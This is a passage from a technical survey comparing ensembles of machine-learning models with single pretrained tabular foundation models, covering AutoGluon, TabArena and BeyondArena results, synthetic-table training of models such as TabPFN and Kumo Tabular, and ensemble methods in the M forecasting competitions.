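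The developers tested the design by removing one component after another and ranking the full system and the four reduced versions on 39 datasets. The full system had the best average rank, 1.9. Removing the repetition worsened it to 2.1, also removing the stacked layers worsened it to 2.9, and then removing the eight-part training worsened it to 3.9. Without the neural network too, it was 4.2. Even with four hours of training, the version without stacking usually failed to beat the full system trained for one hour. Because the removals were cumulative, the last step does not measure how much a neural network adds to the full system.

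The design is still in use. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) applies AutoGluon to data on heavy trucks and describes the same stacked layers and repeated splits.

### AutoGluon against other systems

In its developers' own tests, AutoGluon beat all five rival systems on 23 of the 39 datasets. In a more independent comparison, *AMLB*, Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2024) ran nine automated machine-learning systems on 71 classification and 33 regression tasks, with one or four hours of training on eight processor cores. Some of the team had developed GAMA and H2O AutoML, two of the competing systems, so they had no obvious reason to favour AutoGluon.

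AutoGluon's most accurate mode had the best average rank in almost every setting, but its lead over the runner-up was generally not statistically significant. The lead was larger on tables with more than about 8,000 rows, but several other systems did better on small two-class problems with balanced classes. Only AutoGluon and LightAutoML, which also combines models, did significantly better than the simple baselines in every setting. The strongest baseline was a random forest with one tuned setting.

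Training for four hours gave only slightly better results than training for one. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the other systems were limited by the kinds of model they could build, since more time does not help a system if the best result needs a stacked ensemble it can't build. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the systems differ in many ways at once.

### What people do in competitions

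Data scientists had been building similar ensembles by hand for years. On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, entrants submit predictions for rows whose answers the organisers keep secret. Kaggle's Ben Hamner, quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *Use Random Forest*, found that ensembles of decision trees did best in most classification contests. Some winners went further and stacked several layers of models. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues cite the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, and Kaggle's Otto Group contest to sort products into categories.

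They also entered AutoGluon in 11 past Kaggle contests. In the Otto contest it would have placed 42nd of 3,505 teams after four hours of training and 23rd after 24 hours. But Otto was one of its best results, and across the seven contests that all six automated systems completed, AutoGluon beat 70% of teams on average. Human entrants can create useful new columns, such as the ratio of a borrower's debt to income, which may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Contests also reward any gain in accuracy, however small, while a company has to pay for the computing.

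### TabArena's design

A comparison of ensembles with single algorithms is only as reliable as its datasets. Erickson and colleagues kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they considered for TabArena, and only 15 of the AutoML Benchmark's 104 datasets met their criteria. Among all the datasets considered, 68 met every other criterion but had rows that were not independent, such as several records from one customer or measurements taken over time. A random split of such a table puts closely related rows in both the training and test data, which can make a model look better than it is.

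The first version of TabArena compares 16 models: six based on trees, five neural networks, three tabular foundation models and two simple baselines. Most models ran with the 200 random settings and eight-fold cross-validation described earlier, and each setting had at most one hour per training split. The experiments trained about 25 million model instances and would have taken about 15 years if run one after another.

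The table gives Elo ratings for six of the models under three conditions. "Tuned" means choosing the settings with the best cross-validation score. "Ensembled" means using greedy selection to average several versions of one model with different settings.

| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
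| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |

CatBoost was the best model with tuning alone. Ensembling added only 14 points to its rating but 220 to RealMLP's, 97 to TabM's and 82 to LightGBM's, so all three overtook it. The ratings are uncertain by about 25 points either way, so the order of the top three is unclear. RealMLP's large gain fits Tenachi and colleagues' suggestion that it benefits from the wide range of its settings.

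TabM is a kind of combination even before ensembling, because it is designed to act like 32 networks that share most of their weights. Every model did much worse with one validation split than with eight-fold cross-validation, and the rankings with one split favoured models that already average internally. Benchmarks that use a single split can therefore give a different winner.

### Combining different kinds of model

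Ensembling versions of one model doesn't show whether different kinds of model help each other. To test this, Erickson and colleagues used the method from TabRepo to build a portfolio of 200 configurations drawn from all the models. For each test dataset, they chose the portfolio using only the other datasets. They then combined the configurations through 40 rounds of greedy selection, simulating the result from stored predictions. This ensemble beat every individual model, as well as AutoGluon, which had four hours to train on each split.

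Erickson and colleagues call the debate over whether boosted trees or neural networks are better for tables a "false dichotomy", because an ensemble containing both does better than either. They would rather see new models that improve ensembles than new models that beat boosted trees. Their results support this view for anyone who wants the highest accuracy. Someone who can run only one model still has to choose, but the choice matters less than the debate suggests. In the paper's significance tests, the top group of statistically indistinguishable models always included at least one neural network and one boosted-tree model.

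The weights in the combined ensemble are a poor guide to which models matter most. The highest-rated models did not always receive the largest weights, probably because greedy selection favours models that do better on validation data than on test data. The published abstract states that some neural networks have too much weight because they overfit the validation data, and calls for their developers to fix this. AutoGluon's developers had described the same risk in 2020. A model could therefore receive a large weight but contribute little on new tables, and better validation might improve the ensemble without adding any models.

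Tabular foundation models led on small tables. On the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, the foundation model TabPFNv2 beat the other individual models by a wide margin, and with tuning and ensembling it also beat AutoGluon. The overall ratings use a default random forest's results in place of TabPFNv2's on the other 18 datasets, which lowers its position. Newer foundation models have since joined the leaderboard, and their results bear on whether one pretrained model can replace a collection of algorithms.

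### How much accuracy, and at what price?

Elo overstates the practical difference between the leading methods. RealMLP's ensemble leads default CatBoost by 137 points, so it should win on about 69% of datasets, but often by very little. TabArena also reports that, averaged over its 51 datasets, the error of the best method on each dataset is 6.4% lower than that of RealMLP's ensemble, 9.0% lower than default CatBoost's and 21.0% lower than a default random forest's. As a rough estimate, switching from a default random forest to default CatBoost cuts error by 13%, while switching from CatBoost to RealMLP's ensemble cuts it by only 3%.

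Individual datasets show the same pattern, with exceptions. The scores below are ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a customer who left, above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Dataset | Random forest, default | CatBoost, default | RealMLP, ensembled | AutoGluon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers leaving | 0.851 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Employees' access to resources | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.864 | 0.882 |
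| Diabetic patients' readmission | 0.631 | 0.671 | 0.669 | 0.673 |
| Biological response to molecules | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Truck component failures | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

On the bank dataset, RealMLP's ensemble ranks one more pair of customers per thousand correctly than default CatBoost does, but each model's score varies by about 0.009 from one data split to another. On the employee access dataset, it trails CatBoost by a much larger 0.018. Every column in that table is categorical, and CatBoost has special methods for such columns. AutoGluon matches CatBoost there and has the highest score on the last three datasets, though never by more than 0.003. On these five tables, a mixed ensemble is useful mainly because it avoids a bad choice of model.

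The ensembles need much more computing than a single model with default settings. RealMLP with 200 random settings takes a median of about 6,565 seconds to train per 1,000 rows, compared with 7 seconds for default CatBoost. If training time grows in proportion to the number of rows, a table of 10,000 rows would take 18 hours with RealMLP and just over a minute with CatBoost. Predictions for 1,000 new rows take about 10 seconds with RealMLP's ensemble and 0.08 seconds with CatBoost. LightGBM's ensemble trains in about a sixteenth of the time RealMLP's needs and, by its rating, should still beat RealMLP's on 45% of datasets.

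In the AutoML Benchmark, prediction speeds differed by orders of magnitude between systems, and AutoGluon's most accurate mode was extremely slow. Another AutoGluon mode, which takes prediction time into account when building the ensemble, predicted quickly but was somewhat less accurate. A lender that scores applications overnight may not mind waiting for a large ensemble, but a payment system that must block fraud immediately probably can't use one.

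### What the averages hide

RealMLP's ensemble has the highest rating in TabArena because it is rarely far behind the best method, though it was the outright best on only one of the 51 datasets. The three foundation models have lower ratings but were best on 29 datasets between them. A company that needs predictions for only one table therefore learns more from cross-validating a few different models on its own data than from the leaderboard.

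The mix of problems also affects the ratings. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance, analyses TabArena's three types of task separately. TabArena has 30 datasets for two-class problems, 13 for regression and 8 for problems with more classes, so a model that is good at two-class problems has an advantage in the overall rating. Since TabArena leaves out tables that change over time, its results may not hold for a lender whose applicants next year differ from this year's.

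Five of TabArena's seven authors disclose that they also build or maintain systems it compares. Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and Prateek Mutalik Desai develop AutoGluon and maintain two of the neural networks. David Holzmüller co-wrote RealMLP and TabICL, one of the foundation models. Purucker and Frank Hutter co-wrote TabPFNv2, and Hutter is affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that develops foundation models for tables. Nothing in the results suggests that they favoured their own work, and AutoGluon lost to the simulated ensemble. But they chose which datasets to keep, which settings to try and how long to let each model train, and such choices can affect a close ranking. They consulted the developers of many of the other models on settings, and they published their code, predictions and notes on each dataset. Outsiders can check the analysis with little computing power, but few have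 enough to repeat all the training.

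## Can one pretrained model replace the collection?

On tables with independent rows, a single pretrained model now predicts at least as accurately, on average, as the best published combination of models. A combination was still ahead in the summer of 2026, but several tabular foundation models overtook it in September and October. Most of these average several runs or copies of themselves, so they are not strictly single models. Conventional models still do better on tables with grouped rows, such as patients from the same hospital, and on tables with more than about 100,000 rows.

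### Training one learner on many tasks

A well-known early method of neural meta-learning is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017. It looks for initial weights θ from which one or a few ordinary training steps produce a good model for any task:

θ′ = θ − α × (slope of the task's loss at θ)

Here α is the step size. The outer loop adjusts θ to lower the loss at θ′, averaged over many tasks. Suppose one task is to output the number 4, another is to output 10, and one training step moves the output halfway to its target. If the output starts at 0, the step moves it to 2 for the first task and 5 for the second, with squared errors of 4 and 25. If it starts at 7, the step moves it to 5.5 and 8.5, with squared errors of 2.25 each, the lowest total possible from any start.

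MAML still has to train on every new task. Samuel Müller and colleagues removed that step in 2022 with prior-data fitted networks, which are trained entirely beforehand, on other tables. Such a network takes a whole table as input, with labels on only some rows, and predicts the missing labels.

### Drawing an artificial table

The network needs millions of tables to train on. Kong and Das (2026) explain in *Introducing TabFM* that few large real tables are public because industrial ones often contain sensitive information. Their model, Google's TabFM, was trained on hundreds of millions of artificial tables instead.

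*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of making artificial tables. The generator first draws the table's size and column types, then a random causal graph. The graph is a set of points joined by arrows, and each point's value depends on the points that lead to it. Suppose A leads to B and C, and both of those lead to D. The generator might use B and D as columns and C as the target, and leave A out of the table. B then helps to predict C because both depend on A, and D helps because C is one of its causes.

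To fill in a row, the generator gives A a random value and follows the arrows to compute the others. The functions that link the points come from eight families, including small neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and Gaussian processes, which produce random smooth curves. The generator then adds flaws common in real tables. About a quarter of the tables get missing values, such as a laboratory result that exists only for patients with a certain diagnosis. In 30% of tables, some columns rise and fall together, like the items of a questionnaire.

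Finally, the generator fits a small ensemble of randomised trees to predict the target. If the ensemble can't reliably beat guessing the average, the generator discards the table and draws another. This removes tables of pure noise, but also any table whose pattern the trees can't detect, so the network inherits some of the trees' inductive bias.

Other developers use different mixtures. For classification, Amazon's Mitra-v2 draws 35% of its tables from a standard causal generator, 35% from one that mixes several kinds of function within a graph, and 6% from each of five generators that use trees. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose these shares by hand and found that changing them made little difference to accuracy (*Mitra-v2 Technical Report*). These systems still use familiar algorithms, since trees and neural networks help to produce the training problems that one network has to learn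 to solve.

### What the loss rewards

For each artificial table, the developers hide some of the labels and train the network to predict them. Tao and colleagues write the loss for Mitra-v2 as

L(θ) = E[ −Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | Xₛ, yₛ, X_q) ]

Xₛ and yₛ are the labelled rows and their labels, X_q are the rows with hidden labels, and yⱼ is the hidden label of row j. p_θ is the probability the network assigns to that label, and E is the average over generated tables. This is ordinary log loss, except that the input is a whole table instead of a single row.

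To see what minimising it achieves, consider one particular input, with labelled rows D and a new case x. Many different artificial tables contain exactly this input, and their hidden labels differ. Let p be the true share of each label among them and q the network's probabilities. The average loss on this input is

−Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term, the entropy of p, measures how unpredictable the label is even to someone who knows the generator perfectly, and training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true shares.

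Suppose the generator draws repayment functions for the three loan applicants from the discussion of no free lunch, using the unequal weights given there. These weights favour functions in which a richer applicant never does worse. Among generated tables where the low-income applicant defaulted and the middle-income one repaid, the high-income applicant repays in 80%. On these tables, a network's average loss is 0.693 if it predicts a 50% chance of repayment, 0.545 if it predicts 90%, and 0.500, the minimum, if it predicts 80%. With equal weights, the high-income applicant would repay in half of these tables, so the network would learn nothing useful.

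Statisticians call p the posterior predictive distribution, and Bayes' rule gives it as

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, f) × p(f | D)

The sum is a weighted ensemble of every rule f that the generator can produce, where the weight p(f | D) is the probability of that rule given the labelled rows. Training alone pushes the network's output towards the value of this sum, so the network never lists the rules or computes the sum.

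If real tables came from the same generator as the artificial ones, and training had reached the minimum, no combination of models could have a lower expected log loss than the network alone. When an ensemble improves on such a network, either the network only approximates the sum or its artificial tables differ from real ones. Both are likely. The network has limited size and training, and rare kinds of table contribute little to its average loss. The optimality result doesn't apply to real tables that differ from the artificial ones, so developers put a lot of effort into making the artificial ones realistic.

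Predicting a number needs a different output. Mitra-v2 divides the target's range into 1,000 bins and predicts a probability for each. Kumo Tabular predicts 999 quantiles, which are values that the target should fall below with given probabilities, and is trained with the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, an estimate 10 below the true value gives a loss of 9 and an estimate 10 above it gives a loss of 1, so the average loss is lowest when the true value falls below the estimate 90% of the time.

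### One pass over a real table

Kumo Tabular is a transformer, a network built from attention layers, which update each item with a weighted average of other items. The weights depend on how well the items match. The first part of the network alternates attention down each column with attention along each row, and compresses every row into a list of numbers. The second part works on whole rows. Labelled rows attend only to each other, and the rows to be predicted attend only to labelled ones. The network can therefore process the labelled rows once and reuse the stored result. In NVIDIA's measurements, it predicted 1,000 new rows in under four seconds on one graphics processor at every table size tested.

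The model is trained once, in advance, and doesn't have to be retrained for a new table. The classifier of the largest version, Kumo Tabular-L, was trained on about 138 million artificial tables, in three stages of increasing table length. This took about 11,600 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 64 GPUs, and the regression model took about as long again. RealMLP, by contrast, has to be trained for every dataset, with eight copies at each of 200 random settings.

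The first of these models, TabPFN, came from Noah Hollmann and colleagues in 2023 and handled classification tables with at most 1,000 rows and 100 columns. TabPFN v2, which they published in *Nature* in 2025, raised the limits to 10,000 rows and 500 columns and added regression. It led on the small tables in TabArena's first results. *TabPFN-2.5* (November 2025), from Prior Labs, the company behind the series, reported that the new version could match AutoGluon 1.4 on the whole of TabArena. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) extended the series to a million rows.

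| Model | Developer | Appeared | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | Hollmann and colleagues | 2025 | 7–11 million |
| TabICLv2 | Inria | February 2026 | about 27 million |
| TabPFN-3 | Prior Labs | May 2026 | 53–58 million |
| TabFM | Google | June 2026 | 1.6 billion |
| Mitra-v2 | Amazon | September 2026 | 77 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Prior Labs | September 2026 | 220 million |
| LimiX-2 | A Chinese company and Tsinghua University | September 2026 | 400 million |
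| Kumo Tabular-L | NVIDIA | September 2026 | 214 million |

The figure for LimiX-2 comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026). Size affects performance within a family of models, and NVIDIA's largest version beat its two smaller ones on every benchmark where all three were tested. Size is a poor guide to performance across families, since Mitra-v2 matched TabFM on TabArena with about a twentieth of the parameters.

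### Combinations against single models in 2026

Amazon's AutoGluon, which stacks and weights many models, had added foundation models to its collection by the summer of 2026. Its *Version 1.6.0* release notes compare two new combinations with single models on TabArena-Lite, which has the same 51 datasets as TabArena but fewer data splits. The "extreme" combination contains three foundation models (Nori, TabICLv2 and TabDPT-Turbo) and boosted trees with automatically constructed columns, and companies may use all of it commercially. The "noncommercial" combination adds TabPFN-3, which companies need a licence to use. A method's gap to best is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset has a lower error, averaged over the datasets.

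| Method | Elo | Gap to best | Training (s) | Prediction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.6 noncommercial | 1821 | 5.8% | 159 | 7.0 |
| TabFM | 1791 | 5.1% | 613 | 138.4 |
| AutoGluon 1.6 extreme | 1745 | 6.8% | 137 | 6.2 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 extreme (4 hours) | 1638 | 7.9% | 3,758 | 27.4 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1632 | 9.1% | 26 | 2.4 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1480 | 13.0% | 31,982 | 33.8 |

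The best combination led TabFM by 30 points, which means winning about 54% of the time, and led TabPFN-3 alone by 189 points, or about 75%. But TabFM had the smaller gap to the best method. The combination seems to have won slightly more often than TabFM but lost by wider margins, so a user who cares about the size of errors had no clear reason to prefer it.

In the table, the combination took about a quarter of TabFM's training time and a twentieth of its prediction time, because its members are small. A single model needs less computing than a collection only if it is not many times larger than the collection's members. AutoGluon's table leaves out TabPFN-3's "Thinking" mode, a paid service that uses more computing per dataset. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that this mode, using no model other than TabPFN, outperformed AutoGluon 1.5 extreme and ran ten times faster.

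Tao and colleagues reported similar results in September on the full version of TabArena. AutoGluon's noncommercial combination scored 1793, Mitra-v2 1775 and TabFM 1774. Each rating is uncertain by at least 50 points in either direction, so the three are effectively tied. They left the ensemble TabFM+ out of their main table because TabArena classes it as a four-hour system. Apart from TabFM+, only the AutoGluon combination ranked above Mitra-v2.

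This changed within weeks. On 14 September, Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the new model led TabFM by 84 points (a 62% win rate) and AutoGluon 1.6 extreme by 130 (68%), while taking a tenth of TabFM's time and a fifth of AutoGluon's. TabPFN-3.5's Thinking mode ranked first of 89 entries, beating TabFM+ on 57% of data splits and the best entry that was not a foundation model on 96%. NVIDIA (2026) announced Kumo Tabular on 29 September. On the 19 October leaderboard, Kumo Tabular-L ranked first with 1962 points and LimiX-2 second with 1952. Kumo Tabular-L also ranked first when automated systems such as AutoGluon were included.

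So a combination no longer headed the leaderboard. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026), an Amazon blog post of 10 November, still ranks the model of that name first among single models. This fits the results in the model's September report, which didn't include TabPFN-3.5, LimiX-2 or Kumo Tabular.

The order of the top models is uncertain. Kumo Tabular-L is rated 10 points above LimiX-2, but its 95% interval runs from 1862 to 2124, and it won only 49% of their direct comparisons. But the strongest conventional models, which are tuned and ensembled neural networks and trees, are rated more than 300 points below even the smallest Kumo model, so they should lose to it at least 85% of the time.

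The developers ran most of these comparisons themselves, and the benchmark and model teams overlap. Four of the seven TabArena authors also co-wrote TabPFN-3, and a fifth, David Holzmüller, co-wrote Kumo Tabular. Because the models were trained only on artificial tables, they can't have memorised the test datasets. But Qu and colleagues used parts of TabArena and two other benchmarks to guide Kumo Tabular's development. They argue that this did not distort the results, because Kumo Tabular-L also came first on five benchmarks they had not used for this purpose.

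### How single is a single model?

By default, Kumo Tabular-L makes sixteen predictions for each new row and averages them. It uses the same weights each time but prepares the table differently. One pass might rescale a column by its rank, another might flip a column's sign, and another might reorder the columns. For regression, it drops the highest and lowest fifth of the predictions at each quantile before averaging the rest.

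An exact Bayesian predictor would give the same answer whatever the column order, so any variation between passes is approximation error. Averaging the passes removes part of this error, as the ambiguity decomposition predicts. Qu and colleagues also found that more varied rescalings made extra passes more useful. If the passes' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging sixteen passes lowers the mean squared error by about 9%, and further passes barely reduce it.

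TabPFN-3.5 averages eight passes by default, and its fast version averages four. Mitra-v2 makes eight copies of the pretrained network and trains each for about 50 more steps on the new table, leaving out a different part of the data for each copy. The leaderboard labels it "default", but Tao and colleagues state that it is an ensemble of eight networks trained on that table, and warn that its result is not comparable with a single pass.

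TabFM's default entry uses one pass. Kong and Das also offer an ensemble version, which makes 32 predictions from different views of the table. Some views include extra columns built from products or compressed summaries of the original columns. The ensemble then combines the predictions using non-negative weights fitted by least squares, much as Breiman did for stacking in 1996.

Most of these procedures run the same network several times, so, like bagging, they don't add a second inductive bias. But a user who compares a "single" foundation model with an ensemble of trees is often comparing two ensembles.

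### What combining still adds

AutoGluon's collection scored 1745 without TabPFN-3 and 1821 with it, while TabPFN-3 alone scored 1632. Adding the weaker model therefore raised the collection's score by 76 points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of the time against the version without it. At least in this case, pretrained models were far from making each other redundant.

The models in the collection have changed, though. AutoGluon's original list had no pretrained models, but its recommended combination now relies on three of them and one conventional method, LightGBM. Erickson and colleagues had hoped for new models that would improve ensembles. Foundation models have done that, and they also rank first on their own.

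Different foundation models also perform best on different datasets. Tao and colleagues count TabFM as the outright best on about eight of TabArena's 38 classification datasets, Mitra-v2 on five or six, and EXAONE Tabular on three or four. The AutoGluon combination had a higher rating than any of these models but was best on only one or two datasets. RealMLP's ensemble showed the same pattern in TabArena's first results.

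Counts of wins can exaggerate how different the models are. On ScoringBench, a regression benchmark, Kumo Tabular-L beat LimiX-2 on 68 of 101 datasets, but their scores were within 1% of each other on 59. Two models that make nearly the same predictions will still split the wins, and averaging them gains almost nothing. Averaging two models with equal mean squared error lowers that error by 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, but by only 2.5% if the correlation is 0.95.

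The newest models are likely to be highly correlated, because all of them are transformers trained on tables generated from random causal graphs. They also share design details. Kumo Tabular's generator extends the one from TabICLv2, TabFM's design combines parts of TabPFN and TabICL, and both TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo Tabular have adopted TabFM's way of encoding numbers as sine and cosine waves. As developers copy each other's best ideas, a collection of their models loses diversity, so the most useful model to combine with a foundation model is likely to be one built differently, such as boosted trees, even if it does worse alone.

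AutoGluon 1.6 appeared before TabPFN-3.5, LimiX-2 and Kumo Tabular, so it lost first place partly because its member models are older. A fair test would combine the October leaders with each other and with conventional models, then compare the combination with the best single model. A gain close to the 76 points that TabPFN-3 added would put a combination back in first place by a clear margin. The gain would be much smaller if the models' errors are as similar as their designs.

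### Can a language model do the same?

Language models also learn from examples in their input, so a strong one might handle tables without special training. Czarnecki (2026) tested this in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* by giving a frontier model all the training and test data as text and asking for predictions in one go, without tools.

The language model did badly, and Czarnecki tested five possible causes. The number of columns explained the failure, but noisy data, the text format, the way the model splits numbers into pieces and the number of predictions per request did not. Across 31 datasets randomly projected onto fewer or more dimensions, the language model was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the dimensions increased. In two dimensions it behaved like a method that predicts from nearby examples, but in higher dimensions its predictions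 matched none of 252 versions of classical models.

The experiment tests a model that has to answer directly. A language model with access to code could instead train boosted trees or call TabFM, and so act as a selector. But the experiment does show that in-context learning isn't enough to make a general learner for tables. Training on suitable tables also matters, as one would expect if the training distribution supplies the inductive bias.

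Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, compared models on predicting whether companies' earnings would rise or fall the next year. TabFM was more accurate than several tree-based models and a language model fine-tuned for the task. It also ran faster than the language model, though some of the tree-based models were faster still. Because TabFM was trained on artificial data, it can't have seen the companies' later results, which a language model may have read about. This is a single task, and Huang doesn't expect any class of models to perform best on every task.

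### Where conventional models still win

BeyondArena, a benchmark published in June 2026, extends TabArena to 142 datasets with between about 100 and a million training rows and up to 22,000 columns. Some of these datasets have rows that are not independent. In 21 of them, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows, and in 18, the test rows belong to groups that are missing from the training data, such as a new hospital or country.

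According to the summary on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, foundation models did best on small and medium tables with independent rows. Trees and conventionally trained neural networks still led on other kinds of table, and on very large or very wide ones. Newer models have since taken first place overall, and by October Kumo Tabular-L led the 40 entries with a rating of 1426, ahead of TabPFN-3.5 with 1376. Its position was less secure within particular kinds of dataset.

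| Datasets | Kumo Tabular-L's rank | Entries ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| All 142 | 1st | none |
| Later test period | 3rd | TabPFN-3.5, by 3 points, and one other |
| New groups | 4th | RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM, all tuned and ensembled |
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9th | TabPFN-3.5 and seven tuned networks and tree models |

The weakness on large tables follows from the training data. Qu and colleagues saved the network after each of its three training stages and tested each version on BeyondArena. After the first stage, in which every artificial table had 1,024 rows, the network did about as well as the final version on real tables of up to about 1,000 rows. After the second, with tables of up to 10,240 rows, it did about as well on real tables of up to about 10,000. The third stage used tables of up to 60,000 rows, so the network has to extrapolate on larger ones. Above 200,000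 rows, each pass uses only a sample of the rows, and the others contribute only through other passes, whereas boosted trees can use every row.

Extrapolation to wider tables worked surprisingly well. The artificial tables had at most 100 columns, but Kumo Tabular-L also ranked first on a benchmark of biomedical tables with a median of about 13,000 columns. On 135 targets from Raman spectra, which measure how a material scatters light, all three sizes of the general model ranked above RamanPFN, a model built for such data. RamanPFN's developers had even worked with an earlier version of the benchmark that contained 52 of the current 61 datasets.

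Grouped data cause a different kind of error. Suppose a set of medical records covers ten hospitals, each with its own equipment and habits, and the task is to predict outcomes at an eleventh. Patterns that identify a hospital help predict outcomes for other patients in the same ten, but are useless or misleading at the new one. Most artificial tables have independent rows, so training rewards a network for using every pattern it can find. A conventional model can avoid this error if its developers hold out whole hospitals during cross-validation and choose the settings that do best on them. AutoGluon 1.6 added an option that keeps all the rows of a group on the same side of each split and, for data with dates, always validates on later rows.

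Prior Labs took another route and adjusted its artificial tables to include more grouped data. TabPFN-3.5 still trails tuned networks on grouped, temporal and large datasets, but by less than TabPFN-3 did. Prior Labs notes that the temporal datasets, and to a lesser extent the grouped ones, also tend to be large. On grouped and temporal datasets with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models. The comparison on grouped data slightly favours it, however, because Prior Labs gave its models the group identifier as an extra column on some of those datasets, which is not BeyondArena's usual procedure.

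## Does forecasting tell the same story?

Pretrained models struggled with tables whose test rows come later than their training rows, and every forecasting problem is of that kind. Economists were already working out how to weight and combine several forecasts in the 1960s. In September 2026, the top ten entries on GIFT-Eval, the public forecasting benchmark with the most entries, all selected or combined several models. A single pretrained model now leads on tables, but combinations still rank higher in forecasting. By one reasonable way of scoring, though, their lead over the best single model is too small to detect.

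A time series is a list of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales. A forecasting method uses the values up to a cutoff to predict the next several, and the number of values it predicts is called the horizon. Some problems also include covariates, which are related series such as prices, weather or planned promotions. The standard baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, so last Tuesday's sales become the forecast for this Tuesday. Many benchmarks score a method by MASE, its mean absolute error divided by the seasonal naive method's average error on the past of the same series.

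### The M competitions

Spyros Makridakis began the M competitions in 1982, and they became the field's main test. *Forecasting* (2020) explains that organisers score entries on hidden data, usually the last stretch of each series, so entrants commit to their forecasts without knowing the outcomes. This is a harder test than a public benchmark like TabArena, where the answers are available and developers can gradually come to favour designs that happen to suit them.

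In the first three competitions, sophisticated methods generally did no better than simple ones, according to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022). The winner of the third, the Theta method, combined a straight-line trend with exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight.

M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series and 248 contestants, and 49 teams submitted valid forecasts. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) notes that the organisers expected complex methods to fail again. They were partly right. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods, and all six pure machine-learning entries lost to a benchmark that simply averaged three versions of exponential smoothing. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, put exponential smoothing inside a neural network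 trained on many series at once, and beat that benchmark by nearly 10%. *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (Pawlikowski and Chorowska, 2018), which came third, sorted the series by frequency, trend and seasonality, used a hand-picked pool of statistical models for each class, and set the weights separately for each series.

### How FFORMA learns its weights

The runner-up, FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), automated that sorting. Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues built it from nine simple forecasting methods and a set of gradient-boosted trees. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) describes the procedure.

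1. Hide the end of every series, so that there is something to predict.
2. Compute features of the part that remains, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality.
3. Fit all nine methods to that part, forecast the hidden end, and record each method's error.
4. Train the trees to turn a series' features into nine scores. A softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns these into weights that add up to one.
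5. For the real forecast, compute the features again on the full series, run the nine methods, and average their forecasts with the weights from the trees.

*Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) gives the training loss that the trees minimise in step 4 as the sum of weight × error over all series and methods. This differs from the error of the combined forecast. Suppose three methods forecast 100, 110 and 130 with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the true value is 108. Their errors are 8, 2 and 22, so the training loss is 9. The combined forecast is 109, which is off by only 1 because the errors partly cancel. Averaging works because of this cancelling, but the training loss ignores it.

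The loss is a plain weighted sum, so it is lowest when all the weight goes to the method with the lowest expected error. Perfect training would therefore turn FFORMA into an algorithm selector. In practice, training starts the trees from equal weights and stops after a limited number of rounds, so the weight stays spread over several methods.

That seems to have been lucky. *FRANS* (2022) reports that FFORMA was about 10% more accurate than using features to choose one model, and that removing any one of its nine methods reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. *FFORMPP* (2019) describes a related system that predicts each method's error from the series' features, then uses either the method with the lowest predicted error or the median forecast of the best four. The table gives MASE on the M4 series, and the last column weights each frequency by its number of series.

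| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method, chosen from features | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.64 |
| Exponential smoothing alone | 3.44 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| ARIMA alone | 3.40 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| Median of four, chosen from features | 3.07 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

ARIMA is a classical method that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors. Selection did slightly worse than using ARIMA for every series, while the median of four forecasts beat ARIMA by 7%. The same features could be used to shortlist good methods but not to pick the best one reliably, much as in the selection results for machine learning.

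### M5 and M6

Entrants in the M5 competition, in 2020, forecast 28 days of unit sales at Walmart stores, with prices and a calendar of events as covariates. This time machine learning won easily. Most of the top entries used gradient-boosted trees, and the winner beat the best statistical benchmark by about 22%. He trained 220 LightGBM models on different slices of the data (by store, category and department) and forecast each product with an equally weighted average of six of them. A shop's products share customers, holidays and promotions, while M4's series were mostly unrelated, so a model trained on all the products has much more to learn from. The winning combination was closer to bagging than to M4's mixtures, since all its members came from one algorithm.

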